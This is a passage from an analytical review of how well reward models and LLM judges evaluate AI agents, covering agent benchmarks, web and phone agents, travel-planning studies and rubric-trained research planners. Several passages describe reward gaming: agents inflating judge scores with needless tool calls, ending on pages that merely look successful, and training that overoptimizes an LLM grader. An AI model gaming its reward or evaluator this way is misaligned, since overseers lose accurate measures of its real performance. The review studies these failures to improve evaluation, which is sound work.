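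| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 68.54% | 45.82% | 69.39% | 84.80% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scalar | 66.96% | 66.23% | 67.05% | 54.90% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 66.46% | 61.44% | 75.35% | 56.86% |
| RRM-32B | Generative | 66.45% | 62.10% | 67.15% | 60.30% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 65.88% | 61.44% | 65.10% | 53.92% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 52.78% | 49.08% | 49.26% | 54.90% |

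The groups are too small to support most of the rankings implied by the reported scores. On 51 pairs, an evaluator that guesses has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 51), or 7 percentage points, and would usually score between 36% and 64%. All six scalar models scored between 49% and 59% on safety refusals, which is inside this range, so we can't rank them or conclude that any of them beats guessing. GPT-5's score has a 95% interval of about 75% to 95%, so GPT-5 is clearly better than the scalar models but not clearly better than the next-best judge, which scored 78.9%.

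On the 73 hard multi-turn pairs, guessing would usually score between 38% and 62%. INF-ORM and InternLM2 score just above this range, and their results are not statistically distinguishable from that of Qwen-Plus, whose interval runs from 58% to 79%. GPT-5's 45.8% is consistent with guessing. It is 20 points below the score of InternLM2, a much smaller model, and the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. That would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference if someone had predicted it, but it is weaker because this comparison was picked from a table of 21 evaluators.

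These calculations treat each verdict as either right or wrong. The LLM judges compared each pair in both orders and could earn half a point, so their standard errors are probably a little smaller.

The averages are steadier, but the standard error for Qwen-Plus is still about 1.6 points, twice its lead over INF-ORM. The weighting of the groups matters about as much. Every group has equal weight, so the 51 refusal pairs count as much as the 361 recovery pairs. If every pair counted equally, Qwen-Plus would score 71.3% and INF-ORM 70.2%, while GPT-5 and the Qwen-based Skywork model would tie at 69.0%. These pair-weighted scores would be more useful to a developer whose agent rarely has to refuse anything.

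The scalar models may have trouble with refusals partly because of length. In the refusal pairs, the better run averages 1,219 tokens and the worse run 2,233, including the tool descriptions, because refusing a request usually takes fewer words than fulfilling it. In one pair, a hospital employee asks for a script to switch off a badge check on some tablets for 30 minutes. The better run declines and suggests requesting an emergency exception, while the worse run supplies the script. A reward model that favours long, directly useful answers will tend to choose the worse run.

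The scalar models did as well as the LLM judges on error recovery. Excluding QRM-Gemma, which scored at chance, they averaged 68.5%, while the median judge scored 68.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models can use explicit signals such as error logs but lack the reasoning needed to judge a plan's logic. That explanation fits the results on hard multi-turn planning less well, since several small scalar models outscored GPT-5 there.

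Success on ordinary text was a poor predictor of success on agent runs. QRM-Gemma scored near the top of RewardBench 2 but barely beat guessing on agent runs. The Llama-based Skywork model was far better than the Qwen-based one at predicting chat votes but slightly worse on agent runs.

### What misleads the evaluators

Wang and colleagues also looked at the mistakes and found several recurring patterns, though they don't report how common each one is.

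Evaluators often miss a change in the user's constraints. Suppose a woman asks for a hotel in Alfama and, after the agent has searched, adds that her mother is coming and can't manage the hills. One agent books the Alfama hotel it had already found. The other searches again and books a plainer hotel on flat ground. A weak evaluator may score the first run higher because all its steps succeeded, even though the hotel no longer fits the user's request.

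Judges also often preferred runs with needless tool calls over runs with fewer calls. If someone asks whether Portugal uses the euro, for example, an agent may call a currency converter and a travel guide before answering yes. An agent trained on such a judge could raise its score by calling tools it doesn't need, and a held-out evaluator with the same bias would also score it higher.

Futile retries cause a similar mistake. Suppose two agents each enter 31 June in a flight search, and the search fails. One changes the date and tries again, and the other repeats the same call three times. Evaluators tended to reward any retry, so they had trouble telling such runs apart.

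Judges made two kinds of error in refusal cases. They often preferred "I don't have a tool for that" to a refusal on principle, for example in response to a request to log in to a colleague's airline account and cancel his seat. An agent that declines only because it lacks a tool might comply as soon as it gets one. Judges also overlooked a harmful final step when many helpful ones came before it.

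A developer can test whether the reward model favours tool calls by counting the calls in the old and new agents' runs. If the model nearly always picks the run with more calls, the win rate may reflect the number of calls rather than the quality of the planning. Scoring only the finished itinerary prevents this, but it misses invented prices.

### Loss of accuracy with length

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy is fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and drops sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators do worse than chance. The 32,000 figure is almost certainly the combined length of the two trajectories in a pair, which an LLM judge has to read together. It can't be the length of a single trajectory, because the longest one in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens, including the tool descriptions.

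Even counted this way, very few pairs can exceed 32,000 tokens. Only error recovery and the two groups of hard planning tasks contain trajectories long enough to form such a pair, and the average pair in those groups has between 9,000 and 13,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues don't say how many pairs exceed 32,000. If there were ten, an evaluator that is right 65% of the time would get six or more wrong in about one test in ten, so the drop below chance may be partly noise.

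The LLM judges fell furthest in this analysis, and the scalar models declined more gradually, perhaps because they read one trajectory at a time. Sorting the pairs by number of turns gives a different result:

| Turns in the run | LLM judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

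By this measure, the scalar models lose more accuracy, and on the longest runs they do barely better than guessing. Turn count is not the same as token count, since one large search result can contain more text than twenty short messages. The low scores on the shortest runs are probably due to the type of task, because the pairs about irrelevant or missing tools average only 2.2 turns.

A developer who wants to score full trajectories should therefore measure accuracy on runs as long as the agent's own. It may be safer to give the reward model only the request, the itinerary and the tool results that the itinerary relies on. A script can select these results by matching prices and booking numbers.

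### Web agents labelled by experts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,302 trajectories from four LLMs acting as web agents on shopping sites, forums, maps and business software. Six researchers with experience of web agents labelled whether each run succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. On one subset, a second annotator agreed about success in 89.3% of cases.

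Lù and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and with the rules that the original web benchmarks use to check success automatically. They tested no scalar reward models. Their main measure was precision, the share of runs declared successful that really were. Recall is the share of successful runs that the evaluator recognises. The number of successes an evaluator reports, divided by the true number, equals recall divided by precision:

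| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Successes reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o, given the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, given the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| AER-C, an older judge design using GPT-4o | 67.7% | 71.9% | 106 |

The rules undercount successes because they check for a particular result. If the task is to find a listing for a certain phone, an agent that finds a different but equally valid listing can fail the check. The LLM judges overcount successes, and none had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures.

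AER-C's count of successes is closest to the true number, but only because the failures it wrongly accepts nearly cancel out the successes it wrongly rejects. These errors may not balance for a new agent. If training teaches an agent to finish on a page that looks like success, AER-C will accept more of its failures, and the agent's reported success rate will rise faster than its real one. A rule that checks the database would not make this mistake, which is a good reason to use both AER-C and a rule when one is available.

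The judges were much worse at detecting side effects. Only about 7% of the runs that GPT-4o mini flagged for side effects had them, and in some versions of the test it also missed two-thirds of the real cases. For an agent that books travel, a side effect might be a second hotel reservation that nobody asked for. A script that lists all bookings made during the run would be far more reliable.

Giving the judge more information sometimes made its judgments worse. GPT-4o mini detected 59.1% of loops when it had neither a screenshot nor a text description of the final page, and 16.8% when it had both. With the final page included, the model probably relied less on the list of actions, where the repetition was easy to see. However, its judgments of success improved somewhat when it had the final page.

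### Phone agents and shared mistakes

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 931 trajectories from agents using Android phones. Two to four graduate students labelled each one a success or a failure. They agreed 88.4% of the time on average and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers paired each of six judge designs with each of five LLMs, and the resulting 30 judges had accuracies from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best accuracy is higher than the students' agreement rate, which is possible because discussion removed some errors in individual labels.

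A simple design did best overall. It gave the LLM the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots, and advised it to be neither strict nor lenient. More elaborate designs, such as one that splits the task into intermediate goals and checks each separately, often did worse. As with the loops in web runs, a more complete record was not always easier to judge. GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 fairly clear screenshots and 86.6% accurate with 192 very small ones, at about the same cost.

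The judges' shared errors differed between LLMs, which is the most useful result for a held-out check. Wang, Gu and colleagues collected the runs that at least four of the five older judge designs got wrong, first with GPT-5-mini as the LLM and then with Qwen2.5-VL. With GPT-5-mini, most of the 48 runs were successes that the judges failed to recognise. With Qwen, 71 of the 78 runs were failures that the judges accepted.

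But the mistakes overlap heavily. GPT-5-mini accepted 18 failed runs, and 17 of these are also among the 71 that Qwen accepted. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap among the benchmark's 439 failed runs would be about 18 × 71 / 439, or three. A developer who trained an agent with Qwen as the judge and checked it with GPT-5-mini would catch many false successes, because GPT-5-mini accepts far fewer failed runs, but would miss those that both judges accept.

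Wang, Gu and colleagues think the shared cases may be ambiguous. They also found that both LLMs wrongly accept some runs because the screen resembles the expected result, without checking the details. For example, they might accept a travel agent's run that ends on a confirmation page for the right hotel in the wrong month. The two LLMs come from different companies, so choosing a different vendor doesn't by itself protect against this.

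The benchmark also tested whether accurate judges rank agents correctly. Across the 30 judges, accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how closely a judge's ranking of 24 agents matched the ranking from human labels, while precision did not correlate with it (0.00). The judge with the highest precision, 92.3%, missed over a third of the successes, and its estimates of the agents' success rates were off by 16 points on average.

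This seems to conflict with Frick and colleagues' results, in which a reward model with low pairwise accuracy ranked LLMs almost perfectly. But the phone ranking is an easier test. Each of the 24 "agents" is one of four LLMs on one of six benchmarks, and their success rates run from 14% to 89%. A judge can get much of the order right just by giving lower scores on the harder benchmarks. Two versions of the same travel agent would have much closer success rates.

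Accuracy also went along with better training. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter phone agent on rewards from three LLM judges and from a rule-based checker, and used the checker to measure success:

| Source of reward | Agreement with human labels | Best success rate on 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 27.9% |
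| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 26.4% |

The comparison favors the checker, because it supplied both the reward and the final score. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failures, and the agent trained with it had a slightly higher best result. The two agents were tied by the last checkpoint, so this is weak evidence that false approvals do more harm in training than false rejections. In the story and chat experiments with a reference scorer, the most accurate judge was often not the best one to train with, and four reward sources in one environment are too few to overturn that finding.

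### Scoring single steps

A score for a whole run gives little indication of where the run went wrong, so *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has people label how effective each step is in the runs of tool-using agents. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human labels with Q-values. An action's Q-value is the reward an agent can expect by the end if it takes that action now and a given policy makes all later decisions.

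QVal measures whether a scoring method ranks the available actions in the same order as the Q-values of a strong reference policy. Suppose the Lisbon agent can either pay for a non-refundable flight or first check whether any hotels are free that weekend. If hotels are scarce, paying first has the lower Q-value, because even a very capable agent would struggle to rescue the trip afterwards. The test requires no training run, so researchers can discard a bad method with little compute.

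Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 21 methods in four environments with six open LLMs. Simply prompting an LLM to judge the action did consistently better than recent methods designed for the purpose. This supports using LLM judges for step-by-step feedback, but the reference is again a model. An action with a high Q-value for a strong policy can also be a mistake for a weaker agent that can't carry out the rest of the plan.

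Researchers can also train a reward model on outcomes, without human preferences. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models (2024)* used a tree search, which tries many continuations from the same point, to find which steps tend to lead to success. The resulting model picked the better of two steps 83% of the time on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 67% of the time on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several sources. The paper attributes the lower figure to a reward that scored answers only as right or wrong and a search that stopped at the first correct answer. Accuracy dropped only slightly on steps from other agents, which is encouraging because a held-out evaluator always judges an agent it didn't learn from.

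A model trained on task outcomes isn't trained to match human raters' preference for long or confident answers, so it could expose errors that two preference-trained reward models share. It is a poor independent check if the agent was trained on the same outcomes, because any loophole in the success test would distort the training of both. It also needs an outcome that a program can verify. For a travel plan, a developer could train the model on whether each booking went through, but that wouldn't teach it to judge whether the day in Sintra is too rushed.

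## Travel plans scored by reward models, LLM judges and experts

In *TripTailor*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the same travel itineraries with a reward model and two LLM judges, then checked a sample by hand. In *TRIPSCORE*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected travel experts' choices between itineraries and used them to test a scoring formula and several LLM judges.

### A reward model trained without votes

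Shen and colleagues gathered nearly 4,000 highly rated itineraries for 40 Chinese cities from online travel agencies. An LLM rewrote each one as a timed plan, then wrote the request a traveller might have made for that plan, including the days of travel, budget, hotel class, types of food and pace. The researchers kept 703 requests for testing.

The rest supplied the training pairs. The preferred itinerary in each pair is the one the LLM was given when it wrote the request. The rejected itinerary belongs to another request with similar wording and the same departure city, destination and number of days. For a request for four days in Lisbon with a cheap hotel and plenty of seafood, the rejected itinerary might also be for four days in Lisbon, but with a luxury hotel and steak. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open LLM, on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

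A match with the request therefore replaces a person's vote, which avoids raters' biases. But both itineraries in a pair are good, so the model learns which one fits the request, not which is better planned. It could get many pairs right just by comparing hotel classes and meal prices with those in the request.

Both itineraries also share a source and a style, so the loss doesn't train the model on other styles. In the test, the model has to compare a real itinerary with one that a different LLM wrote.

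The real itinerary has an advantage in that comparison because the request describes it, so the LLMs should have low win rates. All the planners face the same disadvantage, so their ranking should be more informative than their win rates.

### Opposite verdicts on GPT-4o and o1-mini

The LLM judges, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, each read the request and both plans, wrote an analysis, and scored each plan from 1 to 5. Shen and colleagues swapped the order of the plans and averaged the results. The planners were general LLMs, including the two judges. None had been trained on the reward model's scores, so the reward model was held out.

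The table shows how often each evaluator rated a planner's itinerary above the real one. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds self-criticism, and the workflow splits planning into fixed steps.

| Planner | LLM judges | Reward model | Ranks | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 23.2% | 12.4% | 1 and 4 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5% | 20.8% | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini, workflow | 15.8% | 11.8% | 3 and 5 | 4 |
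| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 22.3% | 4 and 1 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.7% | 16.4% | 5 and 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini, ReAct | 6.5% | 2.4% | 6 and 10 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini, Reflexion | 6.3% | 2.7% | 7 and 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini, step-by-step prompt | 5.7% | 8.4% | 8 and 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.0% | 10.1% | 9 and 6 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.7% | 4.7% | 10 and 8 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 60, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 6 × 60 / (10 × 99), or about 0.64. With only ten planners, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.9.

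The judges and the reward model would lead a developer to opposite decisions about replacing GPT-4o with o1-mini, which is more worrying than the overall correlation. The judges put o1-mini ahead by 10.3 points, while the reward model puts GPT-4o ahead by 9.9. On 703 requests, each gap is about five standard errors.

Layout probably explains some of the disagreement. The ReAct and Reflexion prompts specified a bare list of names and costs, while the plain prompt specified daily headings and short descriptions, like those in the real itineraries. GPT-4o mini wrote the plans for all three. The reward model accepted 10.1% of the plans in the fuller layout and under 3% of the bare lists, whereas the judges accepted the bare lists slightly more often. But excluding ReAct and Reflexion raises the correlation only to 0.67, so there must be other causes.

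Trip length may be one of them. The judges rated GPT-4o's plan above the real one 17.8% of the time for trips of two or three days, but only 8.0% of the time for trips of four to seven days. The reward model's rate rose from 18.4% to 26.4%. Plans from DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini show the same pattern. Shen and colleagues trained the reward model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, so the software may have cut the last days off some long itineraries. Counting the plans that exceed the limit would show whether this matters.

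Neither evaluator could look up whether a restaurant exists. When a script checked the plans against the benchmark's database, 96.6% of GPT-4o's plans contained only real places and transport, compared with 78.0% of o1-mini's. This is a good reason to choose GPT-4o, however the judges rated its plans.

### A check by hand

Shen and colleagues also ranked 100 plans from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o1-mini by hand. They report precision and recall for each evaluator, and for a rule that accepts a plan if either evaluator does. Accepting a plan presumably means rating it above the real itinerary. The percentages fit a simple set of counts, in which people accepted 21 of the 100 plans:

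| Evaluator | Plans accepted | People agreed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 18 | 13 | 72.2% | 61.9% |
| Reward model | 19 | 11 | 57.9% | 52.4% |
| Either one | 31 | 19 | 61.3% | 90.5% |

The counts are reconstructed, but they are consistent with the main results, where the average acceptance rate for these three planners was 19.5% from the judges and 18.5% from the reward model. The counts imply a kappa of about 0.59 between the judges and people, and about 0.44 between the reward model and people.

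The judges and the reward model both accepted 6 of the plans (18 + 19 − 31), and people agreed on 5 of those (13 + 11 − 19), so the evaluators had one error in common. People agreed on 8 of the 12 plans that only the judges accepted and 6 of the 13 that only the reward model accepted.

In total, the judges were wrong about 13 plans and the reward model about 18, including 3 that both got wrong. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong about 2.3 plans on average, so there is hardly any sign that they tend to make the same mistakes. The most likely reason is that this reward model was trained on neither people's votes nor an LLM's verdicts.

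With counts this small, one or two different rankings would change the result. Shen and colleagues don't say how many people ranked the plans or how well they agreed. The planners also hadn't trained on the judges' scores, which could have increased the overlap.

For their final results, the researchers accepted a plan if either evaluator did. This rule included nearly all the plans that people accepted, but people rejected 12 of the 31 plans it accepted.

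### Expert choices between similar plans

Qu and colleagues, most of them at the travel company Trip.com, had three LLMs (GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B) plan trips for 3,000 requests. They discarded plans that broke basic rules, for example by scheduling a visit to a closed museum, which left 1,468 pairs of plans. They recruited 203 professional trip designers and assigned each of them destinations they knew. Three experts judged each pair and could choose either plan or say that neither was good enough.

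Two experts gave the same answer 71.69% of the time (κ = 0.54), and all three agreed on 59.00% of pairs. The experts had at least two years' experience, so much of their disagreement is probably about taste.

The scoring formula gives a plan −3 if it breaks the required format or misstates the supplied information, and 0 if it fails a common-sense check. A plan that passes gets

2 + w₃ × (average of the quality scores) + w₄ × (average of the preference scores),

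where both averages are weighted. Most of the quality scores come from rules. A day loses points if it has less than 4 or more than 10 hours of activities, and so does a needless change of hotel. An LLM marks the choice of landmarks and the variety of attractions. If the user wrote a free-text request, an LLM also marks how well the plan fulfils it. Qu and colleagues chose the 13 weights by trying combinations and keeping the one that matched the experts best.

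They also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the same features. This is the study's closest equivalent to a preference-trained reward model because it learns from people's choices, but it takes a list of sub-scores as input, not the plan's text.

| Evaluator | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Scoring formula | 60.29% |
| Bradley-Terry model on the same features | 58.20% |
| LLM judges comparing two plans | 54% to 60% |

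Qu and colleagues report a 95% interval of 53.4% to 66.7% for the formula's accuracy. They calculated it with a bootstrap, which redraws the pairs at random many times and recalculates the accuracy each time. They say they used all 1,468 pairs, but that many would give an interval of only about 2.5 points on either side. The ends of the interval match 109/204 and 136/204, and the formula's accuracy of 60.29% matches 123/204, so the calculation almost certainly used 204 pairs.

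The formula beat the Bradley-Terry model by about four pairs out of 204. If the two disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, the standard error of the gap would be about 3 percentage points, more than the gap itself. So there is no good evidence that the formula is better than the Bradley-Terry model or the best LLM judges. It does beat guessing, since its interval excludes 50%.

One of the robustness tests could hardly have failed. Qu and colleagues multiplied w₃ and w₄ by the same factor and found that agreement with the experts barely changed. Every plan in these pairs had passed the basic checks and started from the same 2 points, so doubling both multipliers doubles the gap between two plans' scores but can't change which plan scores higher.

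### Why other travel studies report higher agreement

LLM judges look much better in some other studies of travel plans, mainly because the task was easier or the question was different. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.82 between GPT-4o and three people who rated 100 plans from 1 to 5. The researchers built those plans to differ in how personalized they were, so some were plainly better than others, whereas both plans in each of the experts' pairs were workable and came from capable LLMs. Weighted kappa also counts ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement.

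*GroupTravelBench* (2026) tests agents that plan for several people at once, and its LLM judge's scores were closer to those of human raters. On 100 trajectories rated from 1 to 5, two people's scores differed by 0.62 points on average, and the judge's scores differed from a person's by not much more, 0.77. These averages don't show whether the judge favours one agent.

In *Trip+* (2026), people checked an LLM's written reasons for its scores on 50 itineraries and judged 93.0% of the reasons consistent with the plan, the traveller's profile and the scoring rules. This is a weaker test of preference, because someone can accept the reasons for giving a packed day 4 out of 5 and still prefer a different itinerary.

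Human labels can also be wrong. *DeepTravel* (2025) compares people with an LLM judge on 200 samples. The judge was 82% accurate when measured against the human labels. After a second check, accuracy was 89% for the judge and 93% for the people, so about 7 points of the judge's apparent error had come from the labels.

### Correcting for disagreement among experts

Qu and colleagues try to allow for noisy labels in the same spirit. They suppose that each pair has a true answer out of K = 3 options, and that every expert finds it with probability r and otherwise picks one of the wrong options at random. Two experts then agree with probability

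A = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1).

Setting A to 0.7169 gives r = 83.9%. For an evaluator that finds the true answer with probability m, agreement with one expert is mr + (1 − m)(1 − r) / (K − 1). Setting this to 60.29% gives m = 68.9%. The paper divides 68.9 by 83.9 and concludes that the formula reaches 82.1% of the human ceiling.

Dividing the two numbers is questionable because of how the 60.29% was measured, even though both are meant to be rates of finding the true answer. The experts had three options, but the formula almost always picks one of the two plans. Its Kendall's tau of 0.207 is nearly equal to 2 × 0.6029 − 1, as it should be for verdicts between two options. The labels are also the majority view of three experts, which is more reliable than the single expert in the equation.

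A coin toss would agree with the labels on 50% of pairs. The same equation converts that to a latent agreement of 55.3%, which is 66% of the "ceiling". The chance baseline for the formula's 82.1% is therefore 66%.

The correction can be redone with two options throughout. The experts' 71.69% then gives r = (1 + √(2 × 0.7169 − 1)) / 2, or 82.9%. A majority of three such experts is right with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r), or 92.3%. The formula's latent agreement becomes

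(0.6029 − 0.077) / (0.923 − 0.077) = 62%.

Guessing scores 50% and a single expert scores 82.9%, so the formula's score is about 37% of the way from guessing to a single expert. This version is also approximate because it ignores the experts' option to reject both plans, but it treats the formula and the labels consistently.

Every version so far assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If experts instead always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the others, an agreement rate of 71.69% would mean that they chose at random on 57% of the pairs. The formula would get half of these right, so to reach 60.29% it would have to be right on about 74% of the remaining pairs, compared with 100% for the experts.

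Qu and colleagues check their noise model by using it to predict how often all three experts agree. The prediction, 59.4%, is close to the observed 59.0%, but it had little room to fail. If the experts had only two options, the unanimity rate would follow from the pairwise agreement rate of 71.69%, however difficulty varied. Three votes contain three agreeing pairs of votes if they are unanimous and one if they aren't, so the unanimity rate would have to be (3 × 0.7169 − 1) / 2, or 57.5%. The third option loosens this constraint only a little. Reporting the formula's accuracy separately for pairs where the experts were unanimous and pairs where they split would be more useful than any of these corrections.

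### Training on rules and testing on preferences

Qu and colleagues then trained a planner, using only the formula's rules as the reward. They left out the LLM judge partly for speed and partly so that the planner couldn't learn to exploit the judge's quirks. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open LLM, on 2,094 plans written by GPT-5.4, then tried two methods. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the LLM writes five plans per request and learns from the one that scores highest. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it writes eight plans per request, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

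Each version's plans were compared with GPT-5.4's, both with the full formula and by three experts. The table shows GPT-5.4's win rate, so a lower number is better for the trained planner. Simple requests give a destination, a number of days and predefined preferences, while free-text requests are in the users' own words.

| Qwen3-14B version | Simple, formula | Simple, experts | Free-text, formula | Free-text, experts |
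|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.726 | 0.701 | 0.744 | 0.785 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-5.4's plans | 0.587 | 0.549 | 0.659 | 0.614 |
| Then rejection sampling | 0.515 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.561 |
| Then GRPO (instead of rejection sampling) | 0.459 | 0.477 | 0.522 | 0.513 |

On simple requests, GPT-5.4's win rate against the planner, as judged by experts, fell from 0.701 to 0.477 as the planner was trained. About two-thirds of the drop came from training the planner to imitate GPT-5.4, and a perfect copy would bring the win rate to 0.5 without any reward. GRPO then lowered it from 0.549 to 0.477, a drop of 7.2 points, compared with 12.8 by the formula. On free-text requests, GRPO lowered it by 10.1 points according to the experts and 13.7 according to the formula. The experts confirmed the drop both times but found it smaller, as would happen if the training reward and the full formula shared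 errors.

The size of the difference is uncertain. If each win rate came from 100 pairs, the change in the experts' win rate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The published p-values are little help because some are inconsistent with the win rates. For example, a win rate of 0.522 on at most 219 free-text requests should give a p-value above 0.5, but the reported value is 0.245.

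The full formula is also a much better test on free-text requests than on simple ones. Among plans that pass the basic checks, the parts scored by an LLM can supply about 63% of the points that separate one plan from another on free-text requests, but only about 10% on simple requests. The other 90% on simple requests come from the rules used in training, so the full score is close to the training reward.

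Qu and colleagues ranked all their planners by the full formula and again by the rules alone. The two rankings were similar for simple requests (Kendall's tau of 0.85) but almost unrelated for free-text ones (−0.07). Shen and colleagues also found that following the rules better did not make plans more preferred. Their workflow passed every rule check on 63.3% of requests, against 21.5% for GPT-4o, but the reward model rated its plans above the real itinerary only about half as often as GPT-4o's.

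The free-text results are therefore the best evidence that training on rules improved more than rule-following. The planner had trained only on simple requests, and most of the score came from parts it had never been rewarded for. It still narrowed the gap with GPT-5.4, and the experts agreed that it had. The trained planner scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the rules (1.91 against 1.88) and slightly lower on the parts marked by an LLM (2.11 against 2.15).

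Holding out part of an evaluator can expose an agent that schedules 4 to 10 hours of activity every day but ignores the user's requests. The held-out part needs to be reported separately, though. If an agent gains 0.20 on the rules and loses 0.10 on fulfilling requests, the combined score rises by 0.10 and hides the loss. Even a separate score won't expose a bad rule that experts would reject. For example, if a rule counts four hours in a queue as four hours of activity, only someone who reads the plan will notice the problem.

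Qu and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint for each task. If they used the full formula to choose it, the LLM-marked parts still influenced the planner. They counted only pairs in which both plans passed the basic checks and all three experts agreed. Each version of the planner passes these checks on a different set of requests, so the rows of the table don't compare exactly the same trips. All the results come from a single training run.

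Trip.com also tested the trained planner with its users, who accepted 16.1% of the planner's 113,783 itineraries, compared with 7.35% of the 425,784 from the commercial LLM it replaced. Acceptance by travellers is better evidence than any of the scores, but the two systems used different LLMs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on rules.

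## Research plans, research reports and websites

Qu and colleagues trained a travel planner on rules alone, but a script can't check whether an experiment is well designed, whether a cited page supports a claim, or whether a game is fun. People or LLMs have to judge these outputs, so it's important to know which of these evaluators also influenced the agent.

### Research plans compared by experts

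In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, researchers trained the open LLM Qwen-3-30B to write research plans. Another LLM extracted research goals from published papers, along with a list of what a good plan for each goal should contain. Claude-4-Sonnet cut each list to ten items and kept one goal per paper. A frozen copy of Qwen-3-30B graded each plan, and the reward was the share of list items the plan satisfied. Plans longer than 750 words lost a full point, because the LLM being trained had learned to write longer plans in early runs.

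The training reward kept rising, but from about step 120 Claude's scores for the same guidelines and rubrics no longer rose as fast. The researchers were able to detect overoptimization from Claude's scores, and they kept the version from step 100. But Claude was no longer a held-out evaluator, because they had used its scores to choose that version.

The researchers ran the human comparison once, after development had finished, so it was held out from both training and model selection. They recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare the trained and original LLMs' plans for 100 goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes allotted per comparison. The experts preferred the trained LLM's plan in 70.0% of judgments (±5.3 points) and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original's.

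The experts agreed much less about individual goals. They were unanimous on only 33, choosing the trained plan on 31 and the original on 2. If there were no ties, the other 67 goals split two to one, and the trained plan must have won 50 of them to receive 70% of all votes. Two experts would then have agreed 55% of the time, compared with about 72% for the travel experts in Qu and colleagues' study. Experts who each chose the trained plan 70% of the time, independently of one another, would agree 58% of the time. The true agreement could be higher, because the experts scored plans from 1 to 10 and may have given some tied scores. Still, the result is much stronger evidence that the trained LLM is better on average than that it is better on any particular goal.

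The researchers also had three LLM judges compare the plans. The judges' majority vote matched the experts' majority on 69.2% of goals, with a kappa of 0.30. By the counts above, an evaluator that always picked the trained plan would have matched the experts' majority on 81% of goals. However, its kappa would be zero, and it would pick the trained plan even if training had made the agent worse.

The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the trained model's plan. The judges compared plans for the full test sets, while the experts compared only those for the 100 machine-learning goals.

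| Evaluator | Earlier role | Machine learning | Preprints in eight fields | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | None | 70.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5-Thinking | None | 62.2% | 55.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | None | 80.0% | 64.8% | 69.1% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | Filtered the data and chose the version to keep | 51.8% | 29.3% | 28.5% |

Claude chose the original LLMs' plans over the trained LLMs' plans in about 70% of comparisons outside machine learning. But when it graded plans from the same LLMs against the rubrics, the trained LLMs' plans scored higher. In medicine, they satisfied 43.5% of rubric items, compared with 38.8% for the original LLMs' plans. The judges' preferences in Mahmoud and colleagues' study also depended on whether they had the rubric.

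This makes the gains outside machine learning less certain. Averaged over the three judges, rubric scores were about 12% higher than the original LLM's on preprints and 14% higher in medicine. The test goals were new, but the criteria came from the same process as the training criteria, and no experts compared the plans. A reward model that received only the goal and the plan would have been a useful additional check.

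### More complicated plans

The experts thought the trained plans met the stated requirements better in 77.1% of judgments and proposed sounder investigations in 72.5%. But they preferred the trained plans in only 36.4% of judgments on feasibility, which the instructions defined as having fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity. They also preferred the trained plans in slightly less than half of judgments (43.7%) on clarity about what to do.

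The Qwen grader used in training rated the plans as more efficient in cost and effort as training went on, while Claude rated them as less efficient. The researchers conclude that Qwen is poor at grading the efficiency of its own plans.

They didn't test a preference-trained reward model, but one would probably have scored the more complicated plans higher, since these experts usually chose the trained plan despite its complexity. Even a model that predicted their choices perfectly would score most of the trained plans higher, and its single score wouldn't show that they were less feasible.

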